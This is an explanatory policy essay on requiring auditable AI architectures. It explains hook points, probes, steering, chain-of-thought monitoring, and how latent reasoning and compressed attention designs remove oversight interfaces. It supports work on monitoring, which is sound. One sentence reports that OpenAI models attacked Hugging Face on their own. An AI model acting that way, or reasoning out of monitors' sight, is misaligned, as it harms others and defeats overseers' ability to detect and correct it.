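# Should AI developers be required to keep model architectures auditable?

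## What oversight tools need from a model, and why design choices affect it

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts what comes next. Engineers choose its architecture, which specifies the mathematical operations the network performs and their order. Training then sets the billions of numerical weights those operations use. Nobody programs the resulting abilities by hand. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, observes that developers do not need to understand the mechanisms behind what a model has learned, and that they almost always don't.

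People who judge whether an AI model is safe can test its behaviour from outside or examine what happens inside it while it runs. Tools for looking inside are beginning to be used outside research. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026), which presents software for running such tools in commercial service, reports that Google has put misuse detectors that read internal values into the public version of its Gemini model, and that Anthropic has evaluated similar detectors on production traffic. Each of these tools depends on an oversight interface, which is a feature of the model or its software that the tool needs to read or change internal values or reasoning. Developers choose designs largely for capability and speed, and some of those designs remove an interface. The policy question is whether a rule should stop developers from removing these interfaces, or at least require them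 to disclose it when they do.

### One token through a transformer

The transformer is the standard architecture for language models, and most oversight tools assume it. Suppose the input is "The capital of France is". Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding table then turns each token into a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. If *x* stands for the stream of the last token, "is", a layer performs two updates:

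*x* ← *x* + Attention(*x*)

*x* ← *x* + FeedForward(*x*)

(Real models also rescale the numbers around these steps, which changes nothing below.)

Attention is the only step in which one token uses information from others. Learned matrices, called attention projections, turn the layer's input into a query, a key and a value for every token. The layer compares the query of "is" with the keys of "is" and each earlier token by multiplying the vectors together. It then divides the results by a constant and applies the softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one. These weights are the attention scores, and the output is the average of the values, weighted by these scores. The full formula is softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*ₖ)*V*, where *Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values and *d*ₖ is the length of a key. If the scaled results for three tokens are 2, 0 and 0,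 the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. A layer runs many of these units, called heads, in parallel. If one head in our example puts most of its weight on "France", information about France moves into the stream of "is".

The feed-forward layer, which the technical literature usually calls an MLP, works on each token separately. It expands the token's vector, applies a simple non-linear function and shrinks the vector again. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream for "is" into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token (ideally " Paris"), appends it to the text and repeats the process.

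Every value the model computes while processing a token is an activation. Since all layers add to the same stream, a tool that reads the stream after the twelfth layer gets the sum of everything the embedding and the first twelve layers have contributed for that token. The number of layers also limits how much step-by-step computation the model can do between one written token and the next. Attention in a given layer draws only on what earlier tokens held at that same layer, so a result from the top layer can return to the bottom only through the token the model writes. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to jotting down one's working on a hard maths problem. The model writes an intermediate result in text called the chain of thought, reads it back as input, and gets further than a single pass would allow.

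### The tools and what each must reach

Tools that work on activations attach at hook points, named places in the computation where outside code can read or replace an activation. TransformerLens' *The Hook System*, part of the manual for an open-source research library, gives each one an address. For example, `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` refers to the residual stream after block 5, and `blocks.0.attn.hook_q` refers to the queries in the first layer. A hook point passes its input through unchanged until a researcher attaches a function to it.

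A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a property from a model's activations, such as whether an answer is made up, and it may need to read only one layer. Activation patching copies an activation from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another, to test whether that value changes the output. This requires reading and overwriting the same place in the network, and rerunning the model at will. For example, researchers could save the activation at "Italy" while the model processes "The capital of Italy is" and insert it at "France" in "The capital of France is". If the answer changes to "Rome", that place in the network carried the identity of the country. Steering adds a chosen vector to activations to push the model's behaviour in some direction, so it requires the ability to write to them while the model is answering.

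Some tools combine these operations. In Blum and colleagues' running example, a tool reads the activations at layer 12 and compares them with a vector that represents a certain kind of request. If the match is close enough, the tool adds a "refusal" vector at layers 15 to 23. This works only if the layers run in a known order and the software lets a tool act between them.

A chain-of-thought monitor, which is a person or a second model that reads the reasoning text for signs of misbehaviour, needs none of this. It does need the raw text, and it is most useful when the model cannot do its hard reasoning outside that text.

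An auditor can access an activation without understanding what it represents. Neurons and attention heads tend to respond to several unrelated things, and some representations appear to spread over more than one layer, so Sharkey and colleagues conclude that a network does not naturally divide into the parts its designers named. A rule that preserves hook points would preserve access to the activations that interpretability researchers study, but whether anyone can make good use of them is a separate empirical question.

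### Three levels of access

An inspector who asks for an activation and does not get it may be facing any of three obstacles, with very different remedies.

An oversight tool may fail because the model's architecture never computes the value the tool needs. A model without attention has no attention scores, and a model with latent reasoning, which carries out multi-step reasoning in internal vectors, produces no text of that reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, states in its *Issue Brief* (2026) on chain-of-thought monitoring that standard architectures cannot perform long sequences of reasoning without the chain of thought, and warns that other designs could. Software changes cannot supply what the architecture does not produce, so the developer would have to train a different model.

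Architecture can also make a model easier to study. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compares how models of different designs and sizes recall facts, by examining their circuits, the groups of components that together perform a task. In some of the models, every attention head had its own keys and values; in others, groups of heads shared them, which developers adopted to make models cheaper to run. This difference was a more reliable predictor of how concentrated the circuits were than the number of weights, and the circuits in the models with sharing stayed in place when the facts changed. The evidence is narrow, because the study could not fully separate the effect of architecture from that of training and leaves open whether circuits for deception would follow the same pattern. Still, it suggests that a design chosen for efficiency need not be worse for oversight.

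Often the obstacle is not the architecture but its implementation, the software that runs it. Two implementations can compute the same function and expose different intermediate values. The standard example is FlashAttention, a widely used program for AI chips. It is a fused kernel, which means it performs several operations at once without storing the values in between. It processes the keys in blocks in the chip's small fast memory, adds each block's contribution to a running total and discards the block's scores. The output is exact attention, but the complete table of attention scores never exists in main memory. Blum and colleagues wrote a variant that exports the scores a tool needs without changing the model.

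The software around such kernels can be just as restrictive. vLLM, a major open-source program for serving models to users, limits what outside code can do with internal states, and *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) describes a plug-in that lets operators read and alter them. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) reports that most serving engines' built-in observation tools either cover only a predefined set of points or work with only one engine. In all these cases, the weights still define the missing values, so whoever holds the weights can usually recover them by running an audit copy, which is the same model in slower software that exposes its internals.

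The copy has to compute what the deployed model computes, which can be difficult to ensure. TransformerLens used to rewrite each supported architecture in its own code, and any difference from the original could introduce bugs. Its current version wraps the original code instead.

The last obstacle is that the owner of a deployed service may refuse access. OpenAI's developer documentation, *Reasoning models*, says that the company does not expose its models' raw reasoning text and offers a summary instead. Professional evaluators get only slightly more access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that outside evaluators often get only black-box access, meaning they can send queries and examine the outputs, sometimes with the chain of thought, but cannot examine activations or weights. *Frontier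 AI Auditing* (2026) describes this as typical of most current third-party evaluations.

Owners have arguments for refusing access. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that an outsider can work out details of a model's size and architecture from its output probabilities alone. The Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend that developers publish raw chains of thought, because public exposure could pressure them to tidy up the text. Whether or not these arguments are sound, the remedy at this level is permission, by contract or by law.

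Drafters should be careful with the term "grey-box" because sources define it differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which deals with investigations after an incident, uses it for an investigator who has logs and prompts but no access to model internals. Charnock and colleagues use it to mean limited access to the internals.

An audit also depends on all of these levels together. A law that gave inspectors every weight and activation of a latent-reasoning model would give them vectors rather than readable sentences. Even a conventional transformer is opaque to a regulator who can only send it prompts. A requirement on architecture therefore makes sense for losses that nobody can repair afterwards. A duty to maintain an audit copy may be enough when an attention score is missing, and a right of access may be enough when a developer refuses to let inspectors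 in.

### Other meanings of "auditable"

In work on AI agents, which are models that act through software tools, auditability concerns the record of what the agent did. This work, like much of the writing on auditable AI, is not about model architecture. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company's agent that reads customer records and sends an email disclosing something it should not have. An auditor must then reconstruct what happened, decide whether it broke a policy and find out who or what was responsible. Nian, Yuan and colleagues write that the relevant unit is the actions that bear on policy, such as tool calls, file operations and approvals, and "not every latent model state". Their scheme, which does not depend on how the model computes, checks each action before it runs and keeps a tamper-evident record. In their tests, this added a median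 of 8.3 milliseconds.

A second usage concerns documentation and records. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) lists documentation, traceable data and access to logs among the conditions for outside scrutiny, and cites the European Union's AI Act, which requires technical documentation and the archiving of system logs. This usage also covers the model cards and system cards that developers publish with new models, which *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes as attempts to standardise disclosures about capabilities, data and limitations.

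A developer could fully meet both of these demands with a model that reasons entirely in vectors. An architecture is auditable when its design keeps the oversight interfaces in place. These senses of auditability overlap at one point, because an agent's log can include its chain of thought if the model still writes one.

### A strong and a weak requirement

The strong form of the requirement forbids designs that break the interfaces oversight tools need. Its advocates are mostly concerned with latent reasoning, which they nickname "neuralese". In an online discussion, *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, one participant defends a commitment of the form "do not train neuralese models" against a proposal to judge each finished model by whether a monitor can catch it in sabotage. The weak form lets developers choose any design but requires them to report how it affects oversight.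 Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies for regular, externally verified reports and a published policy on such architectures, and *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* asks for a set of standard indicators. The Frontier Model Forum takes an intermediate position, a voluntary norm that developers should, "all else equal", prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning until interpretability methods give similar insight.

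All of these proposals are about reasoning and communication that people can read. A requirement that also protected hook points or separate attention projections would go further and would need its own justification.

The case for a binding rule of either kind starts with competition between developers. If reasoning outside human language gives comparable performance at lower cost, each developer may adopt it for fear of falling behind, even if all of them would prefer that nobody did. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), treats this as a coordination problem that agreements or legislation could help solve.

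In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum still described latent-reasoning architectures as a possibility. At the start of September, The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* that OpenAI had built its forthcoming Astra model with a technique that leaves less of the model's reasoning visible. OpenAI replied that it had limited the technique so that the reasoning stayed legible. In *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026), several safety experts said they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, which other companies might follow and extend. In July, several of OpenAI's models had attacked the company Hugging Face on their own. According to Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways OpenAI and outside evaluators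 could piece together what had happened.

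## Listing the interfaces: hook points and separate attention projections

A rule requiring models to be "hookable" is too vague to enforce until someone lists the places where a hook must fit. The closest thing to a ready-made list comes from TransformerLens, which released version 3.0 in April 2026. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* gives each hook point a name and an expected shape (the number of values in the activation and their arrangement), both of which software can check.

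The table below shows the main entries. The sizes are for one ten-token prompt in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers, 12 attention heads per layer and a residual stream 768 numbers wide. Processing several prompts at once, as a batch, adds a dimension to most of these arrays.

| Interface | Hook point in block *i* | Shape for one prompt | GPT-2 small, 10 tokens | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
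| Residual stream in and out | `hook_in`, `hook_out` | tokens × width | 10 × 768 | Probes, steering, patching |
| Queries, keys, values | `attn.q.hook_out`, and the same for `k` and `v` | tokens × heads × head size | 10 × 12 × 64 each | Finding why a head attends to a token |
| Raw attention scores | `attn.hook_attn_scores` | heads × tokens × tokens | 12 × 10 × 10 | Testing how queries and keys interact |
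| Attention pattern | `attn.hook_pattern` | heads × tokens × tokens | 12 × 10 × 10 | Finding heads that look back at earlier text |
| Feed-forward values | `mlp.hook_pre` | tokens × inner width | 10 × 3,072 | Studying single neurons |
| Feed-forward output | `mlp.hook_out` | tokens × width | 10 × 768 | Tracing circuits |
| Scores for the next token | `unembed.hook_out` (once per model) | tokens × vocabulary | 10 × 50,257 | Measuring the effect of an intervention |

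The raw scores are the numbers before the softmax, and the pattern holds the positive weights that come out of it.

Many tools need only the first row, the residual stream. The tool described earlier, which detects a type of request at layer 12 and adds a refusal vector at later layers, reads and writes only this stream. The "logit lens" also needs only the stream, which it passes from a middle layer through the model's final matrix to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. Circuit research needs more rows. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes circuits made of attention heads and feed-forward layers. Its examples include query–key circuits, which explain why a head favours certain token positions and can't be traced without access to queries and keys.

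Some interpretability methods need data other than activations. In *TDHook*, a paper on a competing library, Poupart (2025) sorts methods by the data they use. Many attribution methods measure how sensitive the output is to an internal value, which requires computing gradients backwards through the network. Other methods work directly on the weights. A requirement that covered only reading and overwriting activations would exclude both groups.

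The names are also less stable than the places they refer to. The address `blocks.5.hook_resid_post`, used earlier for the residual stream after block 5, is now an alias for `blocks.5.hook_out`, and the maintainers may drop the aliases in version 4. TransformerLens lists `attn.hook_out` twice, once as the residual stream after attention, *x* + Attention(*x*), and once as the output of attention, Attention(*x*). Both have the same shape, so a shape check would accept either. A legal text should therefore define each interface by its position in the computation and leave the names to a technical annex.

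### Rewriting a model or wrapping it

TransformerLens used to rewrite every model in one common program, but now it wraps the models' original code. With the common program, a tool written once worked on every model, but each new architecture took a lot of work to add and support lagged behind the field. In the release announcement *TransformerLens 3.0*, the maintainer, Larson (2026), calls adding models the biggest single pain point of the earlier versions.

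The original code usually comes from Hugging Face's Transformers library, and version 3.0 wraps it with an adapter. The adapter records which parts of the code are the embedding, the attention and so on, and attaches the standard hook points there. According to Larson, version 2.0 supported roughly two dozen model families, while 3.0 launched with 48 architectures and 9,000 models. Support for designs without ordinary attention is still a proof of concept.

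Wrapping also changes which numbers an auditor sees. The old version of TransformerLens converted a model's weights by default into a form that is easier to analyse. The conversion preserves the model's predictions but expresses its activations in different coordinates, so a probe trained on the converted model would not fit the original. The new version leaves the weights unchanged unless the user asks for the conversion.

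Adapters have to keep up with new designs. Raschka's (2026) *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog*, a running catalogue of open models, lists seven architectures added on November 2 alone. TransformerLens' *External Architecture Adapter Registration* explains how anyone can supply an adapter without modifying the library, so developers could publish adapters with their models instead of leaving the work to volunteers.

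A wrapper depends on code that its developers do not control. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025), which presents another wrapper covering more than 50 model variants, describes how a change to that code can cause errors. Layers of the Llama and Qwen models used to return a tuple, an ordered collection with the activations as its first item. From version 4.54 of Transformers, they returned the activations directly, as an array. Code that reads item 0 still works, but it now gets the activations for only the first prompt in the batch instead of every prompt. The program may keep running and produce plausible numbers from the wrong data. A misuse detector monitoring 32 conversations could check only the first. Dumas reports that the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

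nnterp caught the change on the first day because it tests each model as it loads. It checks that activations have the expected shapes, that attention weights sum to one, that interventions change the output, and that skipping a layer does not let information flow backwards from later tokens to earlier ones. The intervention test is especially useful to a regulator, since it can expose a hook that returns a copy of a value while the model goes on using the original.

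Dumas says subtle bugs may get past these sanity checks. For example, nnterp's *Model Validation & Testing* warns that a model might transform its attention weights again after the hook reads them. Attention weights are generally the most fragile item. nnterp can expose them only in a slower mode of the Transformers library, and the 2025 paper lists four model classes, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, for which this support was unfinished.

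With *transformers 5.0.0*, in January 2026, Hugging Face moved from a minor release every five weeks to one every week. *Release v5.6.0* then changed an internal function in a way that makes any code calling it from inside an attention module fail with an error message. An audit tool that passed its tests one month may not work the next, so any certificate of hookability would have to name the software versions it applies to.

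### Splitting a fused projection

The attention formula uses separate matrices for queries, keys and values, but GPT-2's code uses one matrix for all three. This seems to remove an interface, and a rule requiring "separate attention projections" might seem to forbid the combined matrix.

In GPT-2 small, the layer's input for one token is a vector *x* of 768 numbers. The fused matrix *W* has 768 rows and 2,304 columns, so multiplying *x* by *W* yields 2,304 numbers. The columns are simply three ordinary matrices placed side by side:

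*xW* = *x*[*W*_Q | *W*_K | *W*_V] = [*xW*_Q | *xW*_K | *xW*_V]

Each output number depends on only one column of *W*, so the query, key and value stay separate. Positions 1 to 768 hold the query, 769 to 1,536 the key, and 1,537 to 2,304 the value. Each block of 768 contains 64 numbers for each of 12 heads. The fifth head's key, for instance, occupies positions 1,025 to 1,088. A researcher can overwrite those 64 numbers without changing any other query, key or value in the layer.

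GPT-2's code has to separate the query, key and value before it can compute attention, and the Hugging Face version does so in a single line. TransformerLens places a separate hook on each of the three. Joining them is just as easy, and the release notes for version 5 of the Transformers library show how to combine separate query, key and value matrices into one while loading a model. The same weights can therefore be fused in one program and separate in another. A sensible rule would depend on whether the three can be separated exactly, regardless of how the developer stores them.

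### Keys that several heads share

In standard multi-head attention, every head has its own queries, keys and values. While a model generates text, the software stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. This cache can become very large with long texts. Grouped-query attention shrinks it by letting several query heads share one set of keys and values. With *h* query heads and *n* key-value heads, each group has *r* = *h*/*n* query heads, and the cache is *r* times smaller.

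Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 28 query heads and 4 key-value heads per layer, so each key serves seven query heads. The projections still separate cleanly into 28 head-sized blocks of queries, 4 of keys and 4 of values. A researcher who overwrites a shared key affects all seven heads that use it. An audit copy can avoid this by giving each head its own copy of the key, so that the researcher can change one without affecting the other six. But the copies start out identical, because the model never learned separate keys, and no software can supply them. A rule requiring every head to learn its own key would exclude most current models. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* counts this family of designs in 96 of 138 catalogued models.

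The sharing may even help auditors, according to *Architecture, Not Scale*, the May 2026 study mentioned earlier. It compared three Pythia models, which use standard attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped queries, on three tasks. The first tested whether a model can keep track of names. For example, if Mary and John go shopping and John hands over a mango, the model should name Mary as the recipient. The other two were continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens and recalling simple facts. For each task, the study disabled attention heads one by one, starting with the most important, and counted how many it took to cause 80% of the possible damage. A low count indicates a concentrated circuit, which should be easier to find and watch.

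| Removals needed for 80% damage | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Pythia-6.9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking names | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Repeated sequences | 22 | 6 | 28 | 6 |
| Facts known to every model in the family | 50 | 1 | 93 | 1 |

The study acknowledges a confound, since the two families also differ in training data, tokenization and training recipe. Only matched models, trained with and without grouped queries, could settle the question.

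Removals are also hard to compare across models because, as the study's appendix notes, disabling one key-value head disables every query head that shares it. A single removal therefore affects six query heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B and seven in Qwen2.5-7B, but only one in Pythia. Counted in query heads, the Qwen models lose their advantage on names (six or seven against two or three), and their six removals on repeated sequences could cover as many as 36 or 42 heads, against 22 and 28 in Pythia. The gap on shared facts remains after this correction, but when each model was tested on all the facts it knew, Pythia-6.9B needed only four removals.

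It is also suspicious that removing the same first-layer head in Qwen2.5-1.5B did the most damage for both names and facts. The head could be part of a circuit that handles both tasks, or the model could need it to process any text. The study's control removals did no harm, but they were in other layers, so they don't distinguish between these explanations. The results are a reason not to assume that sharing keys harms oversight, but they are only weak evidence that it helps.

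### Keys that the software never forms

The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention in its V2 model (*Hardware-Centric Analysis of DeepSeek's Multi-Head Latent Attention*, 2025). This method saves memory by compressing each token's keys and values, for all heads together, into one short vector called a latent. The cache needs to hold only this latent and a small extra key that encodes the token's position (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024).

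In DeepSeek-V3, the latent has 512 numbers and the position key has 64, so the cache holds 576 numbers per token in each layer. An ordinary head of the same dimensions would need 320, with 192 for its key and 128 for its value, so the entire cache entry takes less space than two such heads would need.

Each head has a learned matrix *U* that expands the latent *c* into a key, *k* = *cU*. The obvious procedure is to form the key and then compare it with the query *q*. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention*, set out the shortcut that DeepSeek's own serving code uses. Matrix multiplication gives the same result however the terms are grouped, so

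*q*(*cU*)ᵀ = (*qU*ᵀ)*c*ᵀ

On the right, the software multiplies the query by *U* once and compares the result directly with the stored latents. This absorbs the key matrix into the query, so the software never computes the keys. For example, if the latent is (1, 2) and the key matrix adds 3 times the first number to the second, the key is 5, and a query of 2 gives a score of 10. With the shortcut, the query becomes (6, 2), and the score is 6 × 1 + 2 × 2, again 10. The position key adds a separate term to the score. The software handles values similarly, averaging the latents first and then expanding the average.

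vLLM, the serving program, contains both procedures. It generally forms full keys while reading a prompt, where that saves computation, and uses the shortcut while writing the answer, where it saves memory traffic. A hook on the keys could thus work for a user's question and find nothing during the model's reply. In the versions that let each token attend to only a selection of earlier ones, vLLM supports the shortcut alone.

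Anyone who has the weights can recover the keys and values. Multiplying the stored latent by *U* gives the key for each head, exact up to rounding, and multiplying it by a second matrix gives the value. An auditor can read keys calculated this way, but changing them has no effect on the model because they are copies. To patch the keys, the auditor must run a version of the model that forms them and then uses them.

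TransformerLens' *mla_attention module* provides such a version. It computes latent attention step by step, with hooks on the latents, the expanded queries, keys and values, the scores and the pattern. This requires reimplementing that part of the model, which brings back the risk of divergence that wrapping was meant to remove. Tools that work on weights also need adjusting, because the usual single matrices for queries, keys and values are not available. The path from the residual stream to a key runs through two matrices, with a token-dependent rescaling step between them.

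### Keys and values that do not exist separately

Two later DeepSeek models go further. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) pools the entries of several neighbouring tokens into one, which serves as both key and value. Some layers reduce the number of entries by a factor of 4, and others by a factor of 128. *Physically Partitioned KVCache Format for CPU–GPU Load Balancing in MoE Inference* (2026), a paper by engineers working on memory management, had to exclude a competing system from its tests on this model because that system divides work between keys and values, and V4 has "no K/V boundary".

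An audit copy can recover part of what is missing, because it could alter a pooled entry where the model uses it as a key and leave it unchanged where the model uses it as a value. But it cannot show how much attention a single distant token received. Only recent tokens keep their own entries, and the softmax assigns one weight to each pooled entry. In the heavily compressed layers, a pooled entry stands for 128 tokens, or about a paragraph of text, so an auditor who wants to know whether the model relied on one sentence in a long document can at best identify the passage from the attention pattern in those layers.

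V4 also changes the residual stream, the interface that most tools depend on. It keeps several running vectors per token instead of one, so `hook_out` no longer has the shape in the first table. A small matrix mixes these streams before each layer's output is added. To keep training stable, DeepSeek constrains the matrix's rows and columns to sum to one, so mixing moves content between streams without changing their total. An auditor can therefore add the streams together to get (up to small numerical error) a single running sum, to which each layer contributes its output times one number. For reading, this is close to the familiar interface. But each layer takes its input from a weighted combination of the streams that varies with the token, not from this sum, so a steering tool would have to choose which streams to write to.

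V4's design also adds interfaces. In its less compressed layers, V4 uses a small scoring unit, the indexer, to choose which pooled entries each token may attend to. Entries that the indexer excludes cannot influence that attention step. The indexer's scores are worth monitoring, but the list at the start of this section omits them, and a fixed statutory list would miss such additions too.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) separates keys from the layers that use them. In the upper 20 of the model's 40 layers, the keys and values for distant text come from the output of layer 20, and some layers reuse those of an earlier layer. Most prompt tokens can therefore skip much of the computation in the upper half, which nearly halves the computation needed to read a prompt. As a result, a probe trained on layer 30 has no activation to read for many prompt tokens in normal service. An audit copy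 could still compute those activations from the weights by sending every token through all 40 layers.

### Naming, computation and principle

These cases call for different remedies, and a single phrase such as "separate attention projections" would treat them all alike.

| Change | What the auditor loses | Kind of loss | What restores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed hook points, new return formats | The right address | Naming | An up-to-date adapter |
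| Fused query, key and value matrix | Nothing, once the output is split | Naming | The order and size of the blocks |
| Latent attention with absorbed keys | Keys and values during the reply | Computation | The weights and an audit copy |
| Fast kernels that discard attention patterns | The pattern | Computation | A slower or modified program |
| Prompt tokens that skip upper layers | Activations in those layers | Computation | An audit copy that runs every layer |
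| Grouped-query attention | Separately learned keys and values for each head | Principle | Only a different architecture |
| Pooled entries in DeepSeek-V4 | Attention to single distant tokens | Principle | Only a different architecture |

Missing component names and uncomputed values do not justify restricting a model's architecture. A developer can fix these problems by documenting the model, supplying an adapter and maintaining a copy that exposes the missing values, though this takes some work and reduces speed somewhat.

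Of the losses described here, a restriction on architecture could prevent only losses of principle, and the two examples show why such losses should not automatically lead to a restriction. Grouped-query attention permanently removes the separate keys and values for each query head, yet researchers study these models with ordinary tools and may find some of their circuits easier to locate. Pooling removes finer detail, so an auditor who needs to trace a decision to one sentence has a stronger objection. But the residual stream remains readable in both designs, which is enough for most probes. A drafter who wants to prohibit a design for this reason should have to name the oversight task that fails without the missing value and show that no remaining interface can support that task.

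## Checking mixture-of-experts and state-space designs

The designs examined so far change how attention stores and uses keys and values, or how many running vectors each token has. Two other families depart further from the standard transformer. Mixture-of-experts models replace feed-forward layers with many smaller sub-networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. State-space models replace attention with a fixed-size state, which the model updates at every token. Some models do both. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.qwen3_next module* documents an adapter for the open model Qwen3-Next, which it describes as combining sparse experts with three recurrent layers (layers that carry a state from token to token) for every layer of ordinary attention.

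### How a router chooses experts

When a token reaches an expert layer, the router multiplies the token's vector *x* by a learned matrix to get one score per expert. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the next steps. The layer keeps the highest few scores and turns them into weights with a softmax. It runs only the chosen experts and adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its weight.

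Suppose a layer has four experts, uses two per token, and gives them scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.7 and −1.0. The first two experts run, with weights of about 0.73 and 0.27, so the layer's output is

0.73 × Expert₁(*x*) + 0.27 × Expert₂(*x*)

The other two experts compute nothing for this token.

A mixture-of-experts layer leaves the residual stream and the attention interfaces unchanged. But to explain what the layer did, an auditor also needs to know the router scores, which experts were chosen and what each expert output.

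The scores show how close the decision was. In the example, the third expert missed selection by 0.3. A steering vector that happened to raise its score by 0.4 would make it replace the second expert, moving about 29% of the weight to a different sub-network. Anyone who steers or patches such a model should therefore record the routing before and after, or hold it fixed, to separate the direct effect of the change from the effect of switching experts. The experts' separate outputs matter because the layer passes on only their sum, which would hide a refusal signal that one expert adds and another cancels.

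TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components package*, a reference page for the library's building blocks, lists hooks for a mixture-of-experts layer's input, output and router scores, but none for individual experts' outputs. This is a gap in the software rather than the architecture, because an auditor who has the weights can compute those outputs by feeding the layer's input to the expert in question.

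### How much text an auditor needs

Routing makes data about any one expert scarce. If a layer has 256 experts and uses 8 per token, and the router spreads tokens evenly, each expert receives 1 in 32 tokens. Collecting a million activations from one expert therefore takes about 32 million tokens.

The same run yields about a million activations for each of the other 255 experts, so surveying the whole layer takes no more text than surveying one expert. Storing the layer's activations takes about a terabyte if each expert has 2,048 inner neurons and each value takes two bytes. Uneven routing requires a longer run, since an expert that receives one token in a thousand needs a billion tokens to yield a million activations.

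The shortage is harder to fix with more text when the behaviour is rare. Suppose evaluators have 10,000 recorded examples of deception and examine one token from each. With balanced routing, a given expert processes only about 312 of those tokens, a small number for training and testing a probe on 2,048 neurons. Evaluators can still use all 10,000 for a probe on the residual stream. The shortage therefore affects research on the inside of experts, but not most of the monitoring tools described earlier.

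### Whether experts are easier to read

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) surveys models that are interpretable by design. It treats mixture-of-experts as a prominent way to build in transparency, because the router's choices can be traced. Those choices show which sub-networks ran, but an auditor must still find out what the sub-networks did.

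Yang and colleagues show that an expert layer is mathematically the same as one very wide feed-forward layer with most of its neurons set to zero. The wide layer's inner values are those of all the experts placed side by side, with each expert's block multiplied by its routing weight (zero for experts that did not run). Multiplying these values by the experts' output matrices, joined in the same order, gives exactly the original output. With 256 experts of 2,048 neurons each, eight of which run per token, the wide layer has 524,288 neurons, and at most 16,384 are non-zero for any token.

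Recording zeros for neurons in experts that did not receive a token gives the auditor a fixed position for every neuron, but it makes the zeros ambiguous. In an ordinary feed-forward layer, a zero shows that a neuron did not respond to the token. In a mixture-of-experts layer, it can also mean that the router never sent the token to that neuron's expert. A tool that averages a neuron's activity over all tokens would mix the two cases.

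Wide, sparse layers could be easier to read because a network with few neurons has to use each one for several concepts, while a wide network can use a separate neuron for each concept. Yang and colleagues tested this with small transformers trained on chess games. They treated each neuron as a detector for facts about the position, which can be checked against the board, and recorded the best F1 score. This score combines the share of true cases a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct (1 is perfect). A model whose feed-forward layer was 16 times as wide as its input averaged 0.53. A model with a layer four times as wide averaged 0.45, even with the help of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to re-express activations as a longer list of features, most of them zero. The two set-ups had similar numbers of weights in total.

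Yang and colleagues argue that standard experts are less interpretable than they could be because many neurons are active at once inside each expert and developers train the router for performance alone. Their own design, MoE-X, sets negative values to zero inside each expert, and its router favours the experts it predicts will have the fewest active neurons. They report that MoE-X predicted text better than GPT-2 and was more interpretable than approaches based on sparse autoencoders.

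More recent evidence suggests that ordinary experts may already be fairly legible. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) trained probes to detect concepts from a limited number of neurons. A single neuron often did nearly as well as a larger group in the expert models, but often did poorly in dense models, which have no experts. However, a neuron that picks out one concept cleanly on a test set may also respond to concepts the test left out.

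Two other designs try to make experts or routing legible. MONET, as Javat and Kazakov (2026), in *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, describe it, brings ideas from sparse autoencoders into the training of the experts themselves. Javat and Kazakov's own design leaves the experts alone and keeps a record of the routing. It gives each token an extra state of 128 numbers that only the routers read. After each expert layer, a learned component adds an update to this state, so the state at any later layer is the sum of all the earlier updates. (The design keeps each number between −5 and 5, and counts only the part of an update that takes effect.)

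The router applies a matrix to that sum, so the state's influence on a choice splits exactly into one contribution from each earlier layer. For example, if the state gives one expert a lead of 1.1 over its rival at layer 12, the record might list contributions of +0.9 from layer 3, −0.2 from layer 7 and +0.4 from layer 11. Javat and Kazakov call this record a routing ledger.

They tested the design on small models from two families, SmolLM2 and Gemma. Each layer had 16 experts, with two chosen per token, plus one that always ran. The state added less than 1% to the computation. Removing its contribution to a router changed the chosen pair of experts in 87.6% of decisions for SmolLM2 and 69.9% for Gemma, so the routers rely on it. A probe reading the accumulated state predicted routing four or eight layers ahead more accurately than a probe reading a version that kept only the latest update,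 by 19.4 and 12.2 percentage points.

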